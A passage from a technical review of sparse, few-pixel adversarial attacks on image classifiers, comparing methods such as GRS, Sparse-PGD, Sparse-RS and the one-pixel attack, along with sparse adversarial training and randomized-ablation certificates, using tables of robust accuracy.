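| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 0.12 | 0.63 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.00 | 0.14 | 20 |
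| CIFAR-10, nine robust classifiers | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 11 to 31 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.24 | −0.15 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.17 | −0.14 | 14 |

On the four robust ImageNet classifiers, the gradient is a fairly good guide to which changed pixel to remove but almost no help in choosing which new pixel to add. The bound doesn't explain the difference, since removing a pixel can change the image as much as adding one. One possible reason is that the search has already tested the pixels it kept, while most of the 50,126 candidates for addition have almost no effect in either direction.

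An attacker uses only the top-ranked candidates, and the ranking could be reliable there even if the correlation over all candidates is low. The next table therefore groups candidates by add score and gives the average change in the margin for each group. A negative change favors the attacker.

| Classifier | Candidates | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-18 | top 0.1% | −0.074 | +0.020 |
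| | all below the top 10% | −0.000 | +0.003 |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (B) | top 0.1% | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| | all others | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L-infinity attacks | top 0.1% | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| | all others | −0.019 | +0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L2 attacks | top 0.1% | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| | all others | −0.049 | −0.013 |

On the two ImageNet classifiers, changing the 50 or so pixels predicted to help the attack most hurt it on average, and hurt it more than changing ordinary pixels did. In these networks, the margin also curves most at the pixels with the largest gradients. On the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the top pixels helped the attack much more than the rest, but only a sixth to a fifth as much as predicted.

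The kurtosis column shows how far a few extreme scores stand out from the rest, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. With values in the hundreds, an attack that follows the ranking closely keeps selecting the same few pixels, which are unreliable on these networks.

The gradient's sign, which sets the new pixel's colour, is somewhat more useful. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess picks the best one 12.5% of the time. The signs gave the best colour in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet.

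Interactions between pixels seem to cause less of the problem than the size of each change does. When one pixel was swapped for another in the experiment, the true effect had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the two separate effects. Small interactions could still add up over 50 pixels.

The gradient may be more reliable for other images and attacks. The experiment used only images that had resisted almost 1,000 steps, which excluded the easy ones, where the ranking may work well. The experiment also changed pixels completely, whereas Liang and colleagues took tiny steps, for which curvature matters much less.

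### GreedyPixel: an order fixed at the start

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient only to choose the order in which the attack visits pixels. The attack computes the gradient at the original image, adds up its magnitudes over each pixel's channels, and sorts the pixels by the total. At each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three channels by ε. It keeps the best combination if that lowers the margin, and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. The pseudocode includes an option to recompute the order periodically, but it uses the original image again, which would give the same order.

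Wang and colleagues argue that this order lowers the loss as fast as possible when the gradient comes from the target model. Their argument is first-order, so it has the same weakness as the ranking in the example with pixels a and b. In their tests, though, the loss did fall fastest when the order came from the target's gradient, more slowly with an adversarially trained substitute model, and slowest with a random order. A variant that could change only the half of the pixels with the largest gradients got stuck at a higher loss.

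GreedyPixel is mainly a black-box attack that takes its gradients from a substitute model. It continues through the image until the label changes or the queries run out, and it isn't designed for a small pixel budget. With no limit on ε, it fooled a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images, using an average of 980 queries, or about 120 pixels visited at eight queries per pixel.

### GRS: the gradient suggests, the loss decides

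Gradient-guided Random Search, or GRS, is the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* builds from its measurements. It resembles Sparse-RS but uses the gradient to suggest swaps. It starts with k random pixels in random colours and computes the margin and gradient. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Decide how many pixels to swap. The number starts at 80% of k and halves at fixed points during the run.
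2. Compute the add score of every pixel outside the support and the drop score of every pixel inside it.
3. Draw the pixels to add at random, favouring high add scores slightly.
4. Draw the pixels to remove at random, favouring low drop scores strongly.
5. Set each channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign.
6. Run the classifier on the new image. Keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.

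The attack stops when the label changes or it runs out of steps. It keeps a list of recently proposed pixels and doesn't propose them again until it accepts a swap. Without this list, it would waste steps on the same few candidates, because the gradient doesn't change until the image does.

GRS rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its rescaled score. The *temperature* T controls how strongly the draws favour pixels with higher scores. GRS uses T = 4 for additions, so a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 for removals, where the same difference makes a pixel about 7.4 times as likely. A very high temperature makes the choice uniform, as in Sparse-RS, and a temperature near zero makes GRS always pick the top-ranked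 pixel.

A low temperature is risky for additions on ImageNet because the scores are so extreme. At T = 2, the draw is effectively between two of the 50,126 candidates on the three robust ResNets. In a test on two robust ResNet-50s, with 500 images each, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

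### Attacks at the same pixel budget

No earlier attack was strongest on every classifier, so Zhong and Liu combined several into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 iterations each. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, and later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to break.

The comparison also includes sAT and sTRADES, two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Zhong and Liu trained against sparse attacks. They generated the adversarial training examples with 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD, allowing it to change more pixels than in the test. The table shows the robust accuracy that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports, using the better of the two versions of Sparse-PGD.

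| Classifier | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GreedyPixel | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L-infinity attacks | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 58.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 73.5% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
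| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 42.2% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (A) | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 34.1% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 58.6% | 26.4% |

GreedyPixel's results come from its white-box mode, stopped after the first k pixels in its order, so at k = 50 it uses about 400 forward passes, far fewer than the other attacks. Its column shows the effect of relying entirely on the original ranking. It doesn't measure how well GreedyPixel works in the setting it was designed for.

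Sparse-PGD, which uses the gradient at every step, beats the gradient-free Sparse-RS on some classifiers and loses to it on others. The correlation between the drop score and the true loss helps predict which attack wins. Of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, Sparse-PGD won on the five where this correlation was at least 0.36 and lost on the seven where it was at most 0.25.

Gradients can also help more on larger images and with larger budgets. Zhong and Liu attacked a standard traffic-sign classifier on images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, with a budget of 600 pixels. Robust accuracy was 18.0% under Sparse-RS and 0.3% under Sparse-PGD. They also found that Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS when both attacks had fewer than about 1,000 iterations.

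GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8 of 18 main tests, about equally strong in 9 and significantly weaker in one. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, but missed 263 that the ensemble broke.

The attacks had the same pixel budget and number of steps, but not the same amount of computation. A GRS or Sparse-PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, which takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query. Per image, the full ensemble uses up to seven times as much computation as Sparse-RS. A stricter test of whether the gradient helps would give Sparse-RS 30,000 queries. GRS still ran faster on CIFAR-10, taking 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 277 to 423 for the published Sparse-RS code.

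### When training makes the gradient misleading

When tested only with Sparse-PGD, sAT appears to resist 20-pixel attacks on 75% of images, but Sparse-RS lowers that figure to 35%. The add scores for sAT and sTRADES correlate negatively with the true gains, so high-ranked pixels tend to be worse choices than low-ranked ones. The colour given by the gradient's signs is no better than a random one.

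Zhong and Liu attribute such failures to the pixel budget. After each step, the attack has to cut its perturbation back to k pixels, which can take it far from the direction of the gradient. This may be part of the cause, but it doesn't explain the negative correlations, which come from changing single pixels without cutting back. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes the failures to Sparse-PGD moving to every new image, even when the margin has risen.

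A calculation in the paper shows how much this can matter. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack needs 10 of them among the 20 it changes. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every new set, it succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps on average.

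### How much the ranking adds

Tests with parts of GRS removed support this explanation. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet classifiers. On sTRADES, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, which made GRS a weaker attack than Sparse-PGD.

The gradient matters much less once the attack uses the loss to choose which swaps to keep. The next table comes from an earlier version of GRS, which performed about as well on CIFAR-10. One variant chose pixels at random, another chose colours at random, and the last used no gradient.

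| CIFAR-10 classifier | Full attack | Random pixels | Random colours | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Robust to L-infinity attacks (A) | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Robust to L-infinity attacks (B) | 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| Robust to L2 attacks | 6.3% | 7.6% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| sTRADES | 58.0% | 59.1% | 60.3% | 61.8% |

Ignoring the ranking weakened the attack by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, and on two of the five classifiers the difference could be due to chance. Ignoring the signs weakened it more on every classifier. So the gradient is useful for choosing which pixels to change, but a patient attacker can do nearly as well without its ranking if the attack checks each swap and still uses the gradient to choose colours.

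The evidence for ranking new pixels by gradient is even weaker on ImageNet. With the final settings for removals and the list of recent pixels, choosing additions by gradient instead of at random lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 points on one robust ResNet-50 and 0.2 points on the other, which is seven images and one image out of 500. The same images were also used to choose GRS's settings. Favouring low drop scores more strongly had a clearer effect, as expected from the correlations.

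GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker sees only the model's outputs. The ensemble still beat it on one CIFAR-10 classifier robust to L2 attacks and, with 100 pixels, on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50. The measurements, the attack and most of the comparisons come from the same paper.

The sTRADES result remains unexplained. For sTRADES, the add scores, the drop scores and the colours all seem useless or misleading for single pixels. Yet GRS broke 101 images that Sparse-RS missed, while Sparse-RS broke 33 that GRS missed. Both attacks tested the same number of sets, so GRS must have used some information in the gradient that single-pixel measurements don't capture.

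## How few pixels are enough

An attacker who can give pixels any colour needs to change very few of them. Changing 10 pixels (1% of the image) is enough to make a standard CIFAR-10 classifier misclassify nearly every image, and changing 100 pixels (0.2%) is enough for a standard ImageNet classifier. The counts are higher for classifiers trained to resist attacks, and much higher if each pixel may change only slightly.

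### Local search and the one-pixel attack

An early black-box attack came close to these counts. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) describes a local search that needs only the probability of the true class. The search starts with a random tenth of the pixels as candidates. In each round it changes each candidate separately, records the true class's probability, and picks the five pixels that lower it most. It then multiplies those pixels' values by 1.5, wrapping any value that would leave the allowed range round to the other end. The pixels near those five become the next candidates. The search ends when the label changes or after 150 rounds.

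On four ImageNet networks of the VGG family, the successful attacks changed 0.40% to 0.55% of the pixels on average, or about 200 to 280 of 50,176. After the attack, three of the networks misclassified 91% to 94% of the test images and the fourth misclassified 72%, including images that they misclassified without any attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack changed 3.0% to 3.8% of the pixels, or 31 to 38 of 1,024.

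Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also checked whether their search chose the pixels with the largest gradients. The top tenth of pixels by gradient contained 23% of the search's choices, more than the 10% expected by chance, but most of the chosen pixels were outside that tenth.

The smallest number of pixels an attack can change is one. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for that pixel using differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions without using gradients. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and makes 400 new ones in each round by combining existing ones. A new candidate replaces its predecessor only if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability.

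The table gives their comparison on CIFAR-10. FGSM used a step of 0.2 on the networks' own input scale.

| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | Network in Network | 1 (0.1%) | 35.2% |
| One-pixel attack | VGG | 1 (0.1%) | 31.4% |
| Local search | Network in Network | 33 (3.2%) | 97.9% |
| Local search | VGG | 30 (3.0%) | 98.0% |
| FGSM | Network in Network | 1,024 (100%) | 93.7% |
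| FGSM | VGG | 1,024 (100%) | 90.9% |

The rows aren't quite comparable. The one-pixel rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The other rates match the error rates in the local-search paper, which also count images that the network misclassified before the attack. The VGG network there misclassified 19.8% of unaltered images. Excluding those images, local search succeeds on about 97.5% and FGSM on about 89%, so the order stays the same.

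In this table, one pixel is enough for about a third of the images, although Su and colleagues say the comparison suggests it is enough for most natural images. Their higher rates, 64% to 73%, come from a version of CIFAR-10 that the competition site Kaggle distributed. That version contains blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged images, and the test included some that the networks had already misclassified. On ImageNet, one pixel fooled the older network AlexNet on 16% of 150 images.

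They also argue that one-pixel attacks cast doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. But the one-pixel attack makes a large change to its pixel. On the Kaggle images, it moved each colour channel by 123 to 145 brightness levels on average, about half the full range. A network can be vulnerable both to one large change and to thousands of small ones.

### What current attacks achieve

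Sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, gives a better estimate of how much an attack can lower accuracy with a given pixel budget. The next table combines its CIFAR-10 results from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* with accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) from Zhong and Liu. The clean accuracy in the first row comes from a standard network similar to the one attacked, but not the same one.

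| CIFAR-10 classifier | No attack | 5 pixels (0.5%) | 10 pixels (1%) | 20 pixels (2%) | 30 pixels (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 5.7% | 0.1% | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% |
| Robust to L-infinity attacks | 87.4% | 44.3% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Robust to L2 attacks | 89.8% | 59.7% | 31.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| sAT, trained against sparse attacks | 84.5% | 72.9% | 59.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

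The attack ensemble reduces the standard network's accuracy to 20.6% by changing only three pixels. Adversarial training against dense attacks raises the number of pixels an attacker needs to change from about 5 to about 20, even though that training included no sparse perturbations.

On ImageNet, the budgets are larger in absolute terms but smaller as a share of the image.

| ImageNet classifier | 20 pixels (0.04%) | 50 pixels (0.1%) | 100 pixels (0.2%) |
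|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 11.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (A) | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Robust ResNet-50 (B) | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| Robust XCiT | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

Training against L-infinity attacks helps much less on these residual networks than it did on CIFAR-10. When the attack changes 20 pixels, robust ResNet-50 (A) is only 1.5 points ahead of the standard ResNet-50, and robust ResNet-50 (B) is slightly behind it.

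Adding GRS to the ensemble lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 15.0% at 20 pixels and 2.0% at 50, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.0% at 5 pixels.

A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker needs to change only about ten times as many. The square-root rule from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues would predict a similar increase. If the number of values grows 49-fold and the sum of the gradient magnitudes grows sevenfold, the average gradient is a seventh as large. Changing one pixel completely then has about a seventh of the effect, so the attacker needs about seven times as many pixels. The match is rough because the two datasets also differ in their number of classes and in the networks people train on them.

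### Training against sparse attacks

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried adversarial training on their own local-search examples in 2016, which improved resistance to new local-search attacks by only 1% to 2%. Croce and Hein later trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD0, an attack that cuts each perturbation back to k pixels. Zhong and Liu repeated this with a budget of 20 pixels. The two resulting classifiers kept 56.0% and 61.1% robust accuracy against PGD0 but only 2.4% and 4.5% against the ensemble, so the training had mainly taught them to resist a weak attack.

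sAT and sTRADES use a short run of Sparse-PGD in training instead. To make the most of its 20 iterations, Zhong and Liu changed the attack in three ways:

- For each batch, the attack picks at random between the sparse and the unprojected gradient, so the network meets both kinds of perturbation at no extra cost.
- The attack waits for 10 iterations without a change of mask before it resets the scores, instead of 3, because frequent resets waste a short run.
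- The CIFAR-10 networks trained with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the 20 in the main test.

sAT trains only on the attacked images. sTRADES uses a method called TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output.

GRS, the strongest single attack, cut accuracy at 20 pixels from 84.5% to 34.8% for sAT and from 89.8% to 58.0% for sTRADES. Running an earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the accuracies under attack to 32.1% and 55.3%, so the 10,000-step attacks had not converged.

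Zhong and Liu report similar gains on larger images, using 500 test images from each dataset. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a budget of 200 pixels reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-34 from 83.0% to 0.0%, and that of one with sparse adversarial training from 86.2% to 61.2%. On traffic signs with a budget of 600 pixels, sparse adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

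However, other results in the same paper suggest that some of these figures are far too high. Zhong and Liu also ran attacks that change only square patches, which can go anywhere and contain pixels of any colour. Two 3 by 3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so a budget of 20 pixels anywhere in the image would also allow any change these attacks make with two such patches. The true robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore can't be higher than the robust accuracy against the two patches.

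| Classifier | Attack on scattered pixels | Robust accuracy | Attack on patches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 pixels | 61.7% | two 3 by 3 patches | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | 200 pixels | 61.2% | two 10 by 10 patches | 10.0% |

The matching names and clean accuracies indicate that both experiments used the same networks. If so, sTRADES keeps at most 46.7% accuracy at 20 pixels, and the ImageNet-100 network keeps at most 10.0% at 200 pixels, rather than 61.2%. The attacks on scattered pixels could then have found the same perturbations but didn't.

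One reason may be that there are far fewer patch placements to search. A 3 by 3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 900 positions, which gives about 400,000 pairs, compared with about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 scattered pixels. The networks had also trained on scattered perturbations, which probably made effective ones harder to find. Zhong and Liu take the patch results as a sign that adversarial training protects poorly against kinds of perturbation not used in training. That is plausible, but these patches are within the budget that the headline figures are supposed to cover. The problem doesn't arise on standard networks, where the scattered attacks are at least as strong as the patches.

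### Why a few pixels can replace a fifth of the input

The 2017 experiment changed 30,000 input values of a photograph, while 50 pixels contain 150. A sparse attack can work with fewer values mostly because it changes each one more. It can move a value to 0 or 1, an average change of half the range if the original value is random. To first order, that has about 127 times the effect of moving the value by one brightness level, as FGSM does at ε = 1/255.

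The table uses four norms to show the tradeoff between changing fewer values and changing each one more. It compares 30,000 values changed by one level with 150 values changed by half the range.

| Norm | 30,000 values, 1/255 each | 150 values, 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| L0, in input values | 30,000 | 150 |
| L1 | 118 | 75 |
| L2 | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.5 |

The sparse perturbation changes 200 times fewer pixels and makes a somewhat smaller total change, but its Euclidean length is nine times as great, and its largest single change is more than 100 times as big.

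Measurements from the local-search experiments on ImageNet show the same trade-off between the number of pixels changed and the size of each change. On the first of the four VGG networks, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report an average change per input value, taken over the whole image, of 0.29 for local search and 1.00 for FGSM. Local search changed only 0.43% of the pixels, but it changed each of them about 67 times as much as FGSM did, on average. Its total change was less than a third of FGSM's, yet it produced a higher error rate, 93.6% compared with 85.5%.

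One can also calculate how the count falls as the permitted change grows. Suppose the gradients follow a Laplace distribution, as in the earlier estimate for GoogLeNet. The fraction f of values with the largest gradients then supplies

f · (1 + ln(1/f))

of the total gradient magnitude. The predicted effect is this share times the step size. For each step size, the next table gives the number of values that would match the top fifth at one brightness level.

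| Change to each value | Input values needed | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 30,100 | 20% |
| 2/255 | 10,800 | 7.2% |
| 10/255 | 1,380 | 0.9% |
| 50/255 | 210 | 0.14% |
| half the range | 71 | 0.05% |

Doubling the step from one level to two cuts the number of values the attacker must change by almost two thirds rather than half, because the attacker can drop the values with the smallest gradients first. With a step of half the range, the attacker would need to change 71 values, which would fit into 24 pixels.

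The calculation assumes that the margin stays linear over the whole change, which becomes less accurate towards the bottom of the table. GreedyFool's results give some idea of the error. Removing its 10-level limit on changes cut the median number of pixels on ImageNet by a factor of about eight, compared with the factor of 19 expected from the table.

### Limiting both the number and the size

A pixel that turns from black to white may be easy to see, so some attacks limit both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. SAIF, the Sparse Adversarial and Interpretable Attack Framework, splits the perturbation into a mask and a set of colour changes, an idea that Sparse-PGD later adopted. The two parts have separate limits, so an attacker can tighten one without changing the other. SAIF updates both parts with the Frank-Wolfe method, which at each step uses the gradient to estimate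 the best point within the limits and then moves towards it.

SAIF works well only on standard networks. At 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, it left a standard ResNet-18 with 3.2% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% for Sparse-PGD. On four classifiers trained against L-infinity attacks, SAIF left robust accuracy at 38.5% to 42.7%, while Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient left it at about 9% to 10%. Zhong and Liu attribute this to SAIF getting stuck in local minima.

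They also limited how much their own attack could change any pixel value, and they call the results adversarial watermarks. The attacker chooses where to place a fixed shape and how to colour it within that limit. The table shows the ensemble's results on the standard ImageNet-100 network, which classifies 83.0% of unaltered images correctly.

| Largest change to a value | Circle, 208 pixels (0.4%) | Letter "A", 1,747 pixels (3.5%) |
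|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16/255 | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32/255 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64/255 | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The size of the change matters a great deal for the circle. The letter covers about eight times as many pixels, so even the smallest limit allows more change than the attacker needs.

The letter at 8/255 and the circle at 64/255 allow nearly the same total change, but the letter leaves 2.0% robust accuracy and the circle 8.8%. Spreading the change out was therefore more effective, although the Laplace calculation predicts that concentrating it works better. The calculation assumes the attacker can pick the values with the largest gradients one by one, while a fixed shape covers pixels regardless of their gradients. Without that choice, concentrating the change loses most of its advantage, and curvature still makes larger changes less effective.

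Without a size limit or a fixed shape, 200 pixels were enough to bring the same network to 0.0%.

### Norms between L1 and L2

An attacker can also get a compromise between few large changes and many small ones from a single limit. The Lp norm of a perturbation is

(|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

which gives the L1 norm at p = 1 and Euclidean length at p = 2. For a p between them, the best first-order step spends the budget so that no value offers a better return than another. Setting the returns equal gives

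|δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

as long as no value reaches 0 or 1. At p = 1.5, for example, the changes are proportional to the squares of the gradients. The formula also covers the steps described earlier: proportional changes at p = 2, a single changed value as p approaches 1, and FGSM as p goes to infinity.

| p | Change to a value with half the largest gradient, relative to the largest change |
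|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| infinity (FGSM) | 100% |

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four image datasets, including CIFAR-10. For p above 1, they used an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack that accounts for the range of the pixels. Because the same limit on the norm means something different for each p, they chose the limit separately for each network, dataset and p so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal value.

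Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between a perturbation's sparsity and its smoothness, meaning how little blurring changes it. The usual choices of 1 and 2 were worse in most cases, and the best p depended on the network and the dataset.

This doesn't say how many pixels an attack needs, because Duhme and colleagues deliberately avoid the L0 count. They argue that nobody can see very small changes, so a measure of sparsity should mostly ignore them. One of their two measures, the Hoyer measure, is

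(√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

where N is the number of input values and L1 and L2 are the norms of the perturbation. It is 1 if a single value changes and 0 if all change equally. Take a perturbation of 100 values that changes one by 0.9 and each of the others by 0.001. Its Hoyer measure is 0.99, almost the maximum, although its L0 norm is 100, the largest possible. It would count as very sparse in this study and as completely dense under a pixel budget. For an attacker who wants a perturbation that is hard to see, the study's measure may be more relevant. For one who can physically alter only a few pixels, it isn't.

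### Proving that a budget is too small

A successful attack proves that k pixels are enough for a particular image, but as the patch results show, a different attack may succeed with k pixels where one has failed. Ruling out every attack within the budget requires a certificate. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* cites two papers that provide certificates for pixel budgets, by Levine and Feizi (2020) and by Jia and colleagues (2022).

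Levine and Feizi's method, *randomized ablation*, keeps a small random set of r pixels, hides the others and runs a classifier on what is left. It repeats this with many random sets and returns the most common label.

The guarantee comes from the hidden pixels. Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's d pixels. If a random set contains none of them, the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen in the original image and gives the same vote. The probability that a set misses all k changed pixels is

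C(d − k, r) / C(d, r) ≈ (1 − r/d)ᵏ

where C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from d. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. The attacker can influence at most a fraction Δ of the votes, wherever the changed pixels are and whatever their colours. If the correct label had a share p of the votes on the original image, it keeps at least p − Δ. When that is above one half, no change of k pixels can alter the prediction.

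Suppose the method keeps 50 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and the correct label gets 80% of the votes. If seven pixels are changed, a random set of 50 misses all of them 70.4% of the time, so Δ is 29.6%. The correct label then keeps at least 50.4% of the votes, which certifies the prediction for seven pixels. With eight, the guaranteed share falls below one half, and the certificate no longer holds.

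The next table gives the largest certified budget for a CIFAR-10 image under this rule. The figures follow from the formula and are not experimental results.

| Pixels kept | Correct label gets 80% of votes | Correct label gets all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 34 |
| 50 | 7 | 13 |
| 100 | 3 | 6 |

Keeping fewer pixels strengthens the guarantee only if the classifier can still recognise the image. With 20 pixels, it receives 2% of the image and will often misclassify it, which lowers the correct class's share of the votes. In practice, the vote share is an estimate from a finite number of random pixel sets, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

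Jia and colleagues certify a weaker property, that the correct label stays among the few highest-ranked ones. This is harder for an attacker to break, so the same votes can guarantee it against more changed pixels.

By the same formula, the budgets in the attack tables are hard to certify. To certify against changes to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, the method can keep at most 34 of 1,024 pixels, even if every vote is correct. For 50 pixels on a 224 by 224 photograph, it can keep at most 690 of 50,176, or 1.4%. The classifier must recognise the object from those few scattered pixels nearly every time.

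Part of the difficulty is that the proof assumes a single changed pixel in a random set always turns that set's vote against the correct label. A real attacker has to choose one group of pixels and colours that works for thousands of random sets at once, and will usually turn far fewer votes. The voting classifier is therefore probably more robust than its certificate guarantees.

The certificate covers only the voting classifier, so it gives no lower bound on the robust accuracy of an ordinary network such as sTRADES. The 46.7% at 20 pixels is an upper bound for sTRADES, and without a certificate for that network, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below that. Measuring the gap between attacks and certificates would require attacking the voting classifier with the same images and pixel budget.

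## Whether adversarial noise has a distribution

Liang and colleagues concluded from their GoogLeNet example that one can't assume the perturbation follows any particular distribution. Later in the paper, they added that the perturbation can be random, with no predictable distribution. Their other reasons were that perturbations differ a lot from one attack to another and that a defender seldom knows which attack to expect.

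The word "random" needs some care, because FGSM involves no chance at all. Given the same image and the same network, it produces the same perturbation every time. Chance enters only when someone picks the image at random, and then every attack has a distribution, if only a very complicated one over vectors with 150,528 entries. What matters to a defender is how much they can know about it in advance. The 2017 conclusion could deny any of these claims:

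- All adversarial noise follows one known distribution.
- Each attack's noise follows a distribution of its own, which a defender can estimate by running the attack.
- Noise from different attacks has features in common, which a defender can use without knowing the attack.

The GoogLeNet example refutes the claim of a single distribution. Full FGSM and the restricted version both fooled the network on the same photograph, and their perturbations have differently shaped distributions. Comparing FGSM with DeepFool would have shown the same thing.

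The example doesn't rule out estimating a distribution for each attack. The restricted attack has an unusually simple one, since every input value goes up by ε, goes down by ε or stays the same. Different attacks can also have features in common. The two perturbations in the example use the same step size and agree exactly on the 30,000 values that both change.

### What a histogram of the changes shows

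Suppose someone collects all the changes in one perturbation and plots them as a histogram. For FGSM the histogram has two bars, at +ε and −ε. One way to compare its shape with others is the kurtosis, which for changes that average zero is

(average fourth power) / (average square)²

If the two bars are equally tall, the average square is ε² and the average fourth power is ε⁴, so the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. In the restricted attack, four fifths of the changes are zero, so the average square is ε²/5, the average fourth power is ε⁴/5, and the kurtosis is 5. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. The step size ε cancels out, so changing it cannot make these shapes match.

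The table extends the calculation to other perturbations. The figures follow from the definition and are not measurements of real attacks. They hold if increases and decreases are equally common and no value is clipped at 0 or 1.

| Perturbation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| FGSM on all values | 1 |
| FGSM on a third of the values | 3 |
| FGSM on a fifth of the values | 5 |
| Change proportional to the gradient, Gaussian gradients | 3 |
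| Change proportional to the gradient, Laplace gradients | 6 |
| 150 of 150,528 values changed by the same amount | about 1,000 |

When FGSM changes only a third of the values, the noise has exactly the kurtosis of a Gaussian, even though its histogram has just three bars. A matching kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that noise is Gaussian.

The histogram also omits the pattern of signs across pixels, which makes the noise adversarial. Randomly shuffling the signs of an FGSM perturbation doesn't change the histogram, but it produces random noise, which seldom fools a classifier. A defender sees only the altered image, so they can't compute the histogram of the noise.

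### Noise that roughly averages out

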